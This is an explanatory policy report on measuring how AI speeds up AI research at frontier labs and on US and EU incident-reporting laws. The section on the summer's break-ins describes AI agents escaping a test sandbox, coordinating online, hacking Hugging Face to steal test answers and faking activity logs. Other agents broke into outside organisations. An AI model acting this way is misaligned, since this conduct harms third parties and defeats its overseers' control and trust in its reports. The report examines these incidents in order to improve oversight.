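| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

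Estimates of acceleration can depend heavily on the date at which an analyst splits the data. For the earlier jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an acceleration of 1.86 with one split date and 4.28 with another. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index are too high because the company optimises for its internal tests.

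METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A third possibility is that Anthropic really did speed up more than its competitors.

The unreleased models were code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Adding them raised the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9, well within the margin of error. They were more useful for establishing the shape of the trend, because they continued at the faster pace after the jump with Mythos. That makes it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump and otherwise kept to its old pace, which Mowshowitz points out one could do from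 the public models alone.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI use causes about 80% of the current acceleration, which means 80% of the increase in the pace of progress, not 80% of the progress itself. If Anthropic now improves at twice its old pace, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace and other causes add 0.2. Without AI, the company would improve at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI accounts for 0.8 out of 2.0, or 40%, of its current progress.

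The guess rests partly on METR's confidence that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. But other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and an earlier acceleration shows that a new technique can easily speed up progress. In public data, Epoch AI found that progress with reasoning models was roughly two to three times as fast as with other models. If a company found another such technique, its scores would also climb faster, even if people had thought of it without AI's help.

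Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report some disagreement within METR's team and say that the acceleration may be limited to "well-specified tasks", which a computer can grade. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also thought that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

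METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR got access on the condition that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could say that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Even the people who saw everything, including Anthropic's own researchers, were unsure how to interpret it.

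McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding techniques but a less convincing one for hiding the size of the speed-up, and METR said the redactions also limited how precisely it could report its estimates of acceleration.

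An episode from August shows what outside access can add. In its public risk report, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, so the public description was accurate but less informative than "about two" would have been.

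The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Based on the policy and her colleagues' findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to the threshold.

### OpenAI's records of delegated work

OpenAI has published figures on its own research twice, first in *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out in September. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since records began in January 2025, though they had more computing power.

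By October the median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400, about four times as much as two months earlier. Use is an input, and a wasteful agent would raise it as well as a useful one, so the November update gives more attention to results. OpenAI estimates that from March to October the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours.

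OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in what staff delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If staff assigned equal numbers of both, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 80% of the jobs, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also lower the rate, since people who come to trust an agent may give it harder work. OpenAI groups jobs by length, which removes some of this effect, but three hours of monitoring a run and three hours of writing difficult code still fall into the same group.

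The task lengths are also estimates, because nobody timed a person doing the same tasks. In the September analysis, an AI system judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI did not expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these measures. As agents take over some tasks, the remaining ones take up more of the total time. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

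1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If an agent does half the work ten times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8. Even an infinitely fast agent could only double the overall speed. The half left to people includes much of the most important work. iXBT reports that staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas together with OpenAI's coding agent.

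### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

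This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's success rates, because those measure how well agents do their share of the work, while Google DeepMind's index measures the resulting models. OpenAI's capability index would be a closer comparison, but OpenAI gives only a single rate for the period since August 2025, which can't show an acceleration.

Google DeepMind reported no significant change in its pace of progress, while METR estimated that Anthropic's had sped up, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace. Both could be right, since one company can speed up while another doesn't. The difference may also be smaller than it sounds. Suppose Google DeepMind had estimated its pace at 1.3 times the old one, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.8. It could report no significant change even though its interval overlapped with METR's. To tell whether the companies differ, an analyst would need the same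 tests, the same dates and the same treatment of unreleased models at both.

The explanations are also hard to compare. METR could rule out faster growth in computing power at Anthropic because it saw the records, while Google DeepMind's account of its above-trend model comes from the company itself. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview covered by The News International in November 2026, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been using the term loosely to mean any help from AI, or the situation may have changed since the company gave its account in October.

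### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than any of these measurements show. The figures below come from The Indian Express and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*.

| Model in use | How many times as productive staff said they were |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 (median) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 (geometric mean) |
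| Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 (average) |
| Most capable internal model, October 2026 | About 12 (average) |

The last figure comes from informal polls on the company's chat system. METR called the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. Individual gains also don't produce equal gains for the company, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and for one another.

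It isn't clear what the numbers mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one reading of the fourfold claim, in which AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considers that very unlikely.

People can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%.

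By that measure, the programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of 119/80, or about 1.5. The same error would reduce the Anthropic employees' figure from 12 to 8, still far above METR's estimate for the company, so misperception of that size can't explain most of the gap. Either the employees overestimate their speed by much more than the programmers did, or most of their gains never reach the finished model.

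The slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) said in February that newer tools did appear to speed developers up, but it could no longer measure by how much. More developers refused to join the follow-up experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

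The refusals probably made the measured speed-up too small. Suppose AI halves the working time of one group of developers and does nothing for another group of the same size. If everyone in the first group refuses to take part, the trial finds no effect, even though AI saves the average developer 25% of their working time. As the tools become more useful, it gets harder to find developers willing to work without them.

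METR raised several of these problems in May 2026, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and had cited a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way because it had few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing, and because earlier METR work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

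The small sample is a serious limitation. Todd describes a later survey of 18 Anthropic researchers, one of whom thought that Mythos Preview could already replace a junior researcher or engineer. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with anywhere from almost none to about 27% of the staff holding that view. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument focused on full automation, when AI could make research much faster long before it replaced the researchers.

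Better survey questions help a little. In a METR survey of technical workers published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The two figures can differ because AI makes some tasks quick enough to be worth doing that people would previously have skipped, and those tasks add less value than the time they would once have taken suggests. METR (2026) found that its own staff gave lower estimates of added value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

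Counts of code avoid the problem of memory but have problems of their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before, and says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) estimated what such an increase would imply for researchers' output. If they had spent half their time coding before AI, a standard economic formula gives

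8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, this estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. If half the lines were unnecessary, the real increase in code would be fourfold, and the first calculation would give 4^0.5 = 2. These are estimates of the researchers' output, which doesn't translate directly into better models.

### Is real work improving more slowly than benchmarks?

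Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is improving more slowly at real work than the best-known charts suggest. The charts use tidy tasks that leave out the half-explained requests, old code and effects on colleagues that are part of work inside a company.

OpenAI's November figures allow a rough test, because they give success rates for real tasks of two different lengths. Under the curve METR uses for time horizons, the odds of success on a task of length t are (H/t)^β, where H is the 50% time horizon. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups gives:

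March: odds of 0.30 and 0.15, so β ≈ 1.0 and H ≈ 51 minutes

October: odds of 0.85 and 0.54, so β ≈ 0.66 and H ≈ 133 minutes

The time horizon on OpenAI's real work therefore grew about 2.6-fold in seven months:

T = 7 months × ln 2 / ln(133/51) ≈ 5 months

That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's November update, as Naam would expect. But four percentages are too few for a precise estimate. If the success rate falls equally steeply with task length in both months, the same data give a doubling time of about three and a half months, which matches METR's.

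The levels differ far more clearly. METR's tests suggest that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, while OpenAI's agents had a time horizon of just over two hours on the company's own work. This is a factor of about 18, which at METR's rate of growth puts performance on real work about 15 months behind performance on the tests.

An earlier METR experiment suggests one reason for the gap. METR (2025) gave an AI agent a few of the real tasks from its developer trial, and the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a person's review. Automatic tests don't necessarily detect missing documentation or a solution that makes the next change harder.

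So Naam is right that the charts exaggerate what AI can do in an actual job, but OpenAI's figures don't show that AI is improving much more slowly at actual jobs. The figures also cover only the work that staff chose to give to AI. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced.

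## 2025 and 2026: what the new laws make companies report

Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for a trajectory analysis in September 2024, and they delivered their final report on 17 June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes the science of AI testing as immature, and much of its advice is about how to get better evidence.

The report calls its approach "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their systems, following standards that policymakers set, and independent evaluators would check their claims. The state would also protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harm from released models. The experts accepted that thresholds for these duties, whether based on training computation or the number of users, are imperfect but necessary. They wanted officials to be able to replace the metric as well as adjust the cutoff as the technology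 changes.

Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which Senator Wiener had written after Newsom vetoed his first bill. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law adopted the "trust" half of the plan more fully than the "verify" half. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington research institute, in July 2025 legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, then removed it from the final text. The law only requires developers to disclose whether they used one.

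### What California requires

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Biden's repealed order used the same threshold. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

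Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Large developers must include the results of their risk assessments and also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Companies must explain whether and how they assess the risks, but they can choose their own tests.

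Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. This is the law's most original feature, because it covers models that the public can't use. The summaries are due every three months, but a clause quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lets a developer choose "another reasonable schedule". The word "any" also matters, because a company has an incentive to assess less if a law requires it to report its assessments but sets no minimum for them, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

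All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

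Only the last of these categories can apply before anyone has been harmed. Late amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. As a result, a company does not have to report the theft of a model's weights under the first category if the theft hurts no one.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services. The report can be very short. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. Members of the public can also report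 incidents, but the office doesn't have to review their reports.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes materially false statements about its compliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. For the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

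Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The internal-use summaries contain the most information about unreleased models, but the statute gives no such permission for them and requires the office to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

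From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The statute doesn't expressly require the office to publish the report.

### New York and Illinois

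New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same pattern, and both will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026.

The three states define a critical safety incident identically, so the new laws will mostly change how fast developers report and who receives the reports. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a New York incident form with the same four items as California's. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write detailed rules, which could matter more than the deadline if the office uses that power to standardise what companies send. Large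 developers will file disclosure statements with the office and pay fees to cover its costs. When Hochul signed the first version of the law, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* said the office would also publish a yearly report on AI safety.

In Illinois, developers will send incident reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). They will also send the agency regular summaries of risk from internal use. Illinois also requires an independent audit, which California and New York do not. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the audit requirement. Illinois and New York can each fine a company up to $1 million for a first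 violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Its threshold for a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and officials can designate smaller models. A developer whose largest model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train has duties in Europe but none under SB 53. If training computation for the leading models grows fivefold a year, it rises from the European threshold to the American one in about 17 months.

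The Act also covers more kinds of harm. CSIS finds that all the American bills it compared define catastrophe by large numbers of deaths or large financial losses, while the European rules include disruption of infrastructure, violations of people's rights and environmental damage. The European rules also require developers to consider large-scale manipulation. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code explains how to assess these risks and sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to their severity.

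As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2025 and let the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand technical documents that record how much computation went into a model, which none of the three American states requires. Much of what the office receives is confidential, but Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows the EU to share information with other countries under a confidentiality agreement. If the United States reached such an agreement, California could get information from the EU about models made in San Francisco.

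### A secret federal review

Companies have no general federal duty to report. Under Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The National Security Agency leads the group that runs the review. A classified set of tests determines whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. The order includes no similar review of biological risks.

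The White House then decided to keep the review framework secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but points out that export controls have long combined secret assessment methods with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key. She proposes that the government publish yearly figures that would not help an attacker: how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended.

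The public may also learn less about capability because of the review. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed federal safety institute, to stop publishing its assessments of models. The center had agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

In practice, companies may have less choice than "voluntary" suggests. In June the government used an export-control order to restrict access to Anthropic's frontier models, and De Mooy writes that the order shut them down for 19 days. She thinks companies probably cooperate because they expect resisting to hurt them more.

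Several bills would create federal duties, though none had produced a general AI reporting law by late 2026:

- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier models. It uses the 10²⁶ threshold.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident.
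- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before companies put them into use.

The administration has also asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers burdensome, and in December 2025 Trump created a task force to challenge them in court. A federal law could reduce the number of reports California receives even without overriding SB 53. The state may let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of its own, even if that rule doesn't require them to send reports to California. Without those reports, the state's yearly summary could lose much of its data.

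### Which quantities the rules cover

The table sets these rules against the six quantities that go under the name of AI risk.

| | California | New York and Illinois, from 2027 | European Union | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No figures | No figures | Training computation | No figures |
| Capability | Risk assessments of the company's own design | The same, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | Risk assessments that follow the Act and code | Government tests of hacking ability |
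| Propensity | What companies choose to test, plus serious deception | The same | Assessments that include loss of control and manipulation | Not covered |
| Safeguards | Descriptions in frameworks | The same, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | Descriptions of safety and security measures | No standard measure |
| Exposure | No count of users or uses | No count of users or uses | No public count | Not covered |
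| Incidents | Four kinds, three of which require harm | The same four kinds | A wider range of serious incidents | Not covered |
| Who may see it | Public: frameworks and model reports. State officials: incident reports and internal-use summaries | Much the same | AI Office, with frameworks often public in redacted form | Selected federal agencies |

The row on exposure is the most surprising, because companies could easily report how many users they have. American legislators were mainly trying to prevent rare catastrophes, so that number may have seemed irrelevant to them, but without it nobody can calculate a rate from the incident reports.

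### The summer's break-ins

SB 53's first serious test was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had attacked its systems, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agent was one of its own.

OpenAI had been testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that some agents had set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems, that about 1,200 agents found it, and that 700 joined the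 attack.

OpenAI did not have to report the attack to California. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Because nobody had been hurt, it could have qualified only under the category for deception, and only by meeting three conditions at once.

The first is that the models deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI thought this was arguable, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The case became stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That evidence wasn't public when Snow spoke.

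The second condition is about the setting. It excludes only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes safety tests like OpenAI's altogether, but Arnold and Llerena's reading, that the exclusion probably doesn't apply, fits the wording better.

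The third is that the incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and here Snow's position is easier to defend. Little money was lost, and a stolen answer sheet is far from an event that kills 50 people. But judging how strongly an incident indicates catastrophic risk requires the details, which a report is meant to supply. Arnold and Llerena would require a report for loss of control or deception, even if no harm followed.

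New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because its law uses the same definition. The state also would have learned little from a compulsory report that contained only the four required items. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know to learn from such an event, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar things had happened before.

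Some of those questions remain unanswered because the outside investigators had limited access. OpenAI restricted them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. The investigation still produced more information than SB 53 would have, although OpenAI set its terms.

Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments and into three outside organisations, and Meta also reported unauthorised access. Reuters later connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover any of these cases. It is still unknown how many similar incidents other developers have not disclosed.

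### Is anyone complying?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can check whether the public frameworks and model reports exist, but they can't check the confidential filings. California appears not to have published how many incident reports or internal-use summaries it has received. Its first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page. An empty summary could mean that no incident qualified, or that companies failed to report the ones that did.

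The first public dispute over compliance was based on public documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's own framework calls for special protections against deception and sabotage in models with high hacking ability. The group said that the model had reached that level but that OpenAI did not appear to have put those protections in place before release. The allegation had legal weight because SB 53 makes a company's published promises enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to word those promises loosely.

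The episode fits a prediction made before the law took effect. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Some of the law's critics changed sides over the summer. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called in August for a stronger SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face attack, but a company can monitor its models carefully without reporting what it finds.

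### California's plans for a stronger law

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including some he had vetoed two years earlier. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked how to require outside evaluators at AI companies and how to make the companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He also signed two laws that prepare for checking companies' claims. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors.

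The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the most detailed guide to carrying out SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (2026), on 10 November. Scott Singer, one of the California report's two lead writers, also led the work on it. The guide presents SB 53 as an answer to the evidence dilemma, because the law generates evidence now that can inform stricter rules later. It calls the law a "critical first step" but says that California still has to build up independent evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. Decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will affect the results for years.

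Carnegie's team had inside knowledge of the subject, which is both a strength and a reason for some caution. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves.

Eight days later, the state released its recommendations. The state, rather than each company, would set minimum safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and use. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would report a wider range of incidents, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the reporting deadline would shrink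 from 15 days to 48 hours.

The panel that advised the state also considered who should choose the auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to be invited back. One recommendation is therefore to consider having officials assign evaluations, so that companies could no longer pick their own auditors.

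The most useful proposal for measurement may be to require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Computing power has a natural unit, and companies could probably get the figure from records they already keep. It would show how much they are investing in the feedback loop that METR tried to measure at Anthropic, but not how well the investment is working. All of these recommendations still need legislation, and California's legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December.

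## Whether compulsory reports can show a trend

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone, because the companies don't have to state how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. The new state laws on AI likewise require incident reports but no count of users or uses. Other industries have had compulsory reporting for much longer, but only some of them can calculate rates from the reports.

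### Crash reports without mileage

NHTSA's order covers vehicles that drive themselves within set conditions and cars with driver assistance that a person must supervise. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or hits a pedestrian or cyclist. It reports less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects. The reports have served that purpose by informing numerous investigations. The order is not currently designed to support "normalized" data, meaning crash counts adjusted for the amount of driving. NHTSA warns that a company with more crashes than another may simply run more vehicles over many more miles.

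Researchers who want to compare self-driving vehicles with human drivers have to discard most of the records. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, described its own attempt in a letter to NHTSA. IIHS (2026) excluded 25% of the records because the event happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It then set aside 78% of the rest as less severe than the crashes people normally report to the police. Of every 1,000 records, that leaves

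1,000 × 0.75 × 0.22 = 165

IIHS asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location and to keep one up-to-date record per crash.

Car makers also differ in how many crashes they hear about. Some receive data automatically from their vehicles, while others depend on customers' complaints. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and NHTSA points out that the manufacturer may not know of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. A maker whose cars transmit more data will therefore report more crashes, even if its cars are just as safe as other makers'.

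In April 2025 NHTSA narrowed the order. Companies no longer have to report a minor crash in which another vehicle hits a self-driving one and does no more than $1,000 of damage. A company's count of reported crashes could have fallen after that date without any change in its driving. NHTSA also stopped asking for a monthly report from companies that had no crashes, so an analyst can no longer tell them from companies that failed to report.

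California collects mileage as well as collisions from companies that test self-driving cars, which is why Abraham and colleagues could calculate a rate there.

### Aviation, drugs and data breaches

American airlines must report accidents, and they separately report how much they fly, so investigators can publish the number of accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Pilots and air traffic controllers can also voluntarily report smaller problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined this system along with others in nine safety-critical industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. The aviation system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and some revealed hazards that no other source had. But a rise in reports could mean that flying had become more dangerous or that more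 pilots trusted the system, so the number of reports can't serve as a measure of risk.

Drug manufacturers in the United States must report the side effects they learn of, while doctors and patients report voluntarily. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't tell from these reports how many people took the drug. Three hundred reports could come from a drug with ten million users or one with 100,000. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, compared 11 American reporting systems and concluded that reports convey little about the size of a risk without figures on use. The legal duty also applies only to manufacturers. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, who also have to report, submit 90% of the reports in a central FDA database, but a manufacturer can report only what doctors and patients tell it.

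The US government has a second vaccine safety system that does produce rates. The Vaccine Safety Datalink uses the medical records of large healthcare organisations rather than submitted reports, so researchers know how many people received a vaccine and can compare them with people who didn't. The equivalent for AI would be to draw a random sample of conversations or agent records and check each one for harm.

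A count without a denominator can still be informative if exposure hardly changes. Japanese companies must report data breaches to the country's privacy regulator. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that the regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring:

October: 830 / 16 ≈ 52 a day

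Spring: at most 200 / 30 ≈ 6.7 a day

The number of Japanese companies with data worth stealing can't have grown eightfold in six months, so either the attacks or the reporting of them must have changed. A break-in at one shared supplier may lead many of its customers to report. AI's part in the increase is much less certain. Attackers probably used AI in many of the breaches, but victims usually don't know which tools the intruders used.

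Requiring companies to report a harm can change the harm as well as provide data on it. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when American states made companies report breaches to the attorney general. The study used consumers' complaints, which the companies didn't control. Breach reports would have been a poor measure of the effect, because a new duty to report can raise the number of reports while reducing the number of victims.

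| Record | Legal duty to report | Measure of exposure | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports for automated vehicles | Yes | None | Counts |
| California's self-driving tests | Yes | Miles driven | Rates |
| American airline accidents | Yes | Flight hours | Rates |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | No | None | Counts and descriptions of hazards |
| Drug side effects | For manufacturers | None | Counts |
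| Vaccine Safety Datalink | No, it uses medical records | People vaccinated | Rates |
| Japan's data breaches | Yes | None, but it changes slowly | Counts |

The records that yield rates all have a measure of exposure, and one of them involves no duty to report at all.

### What AI reports would need

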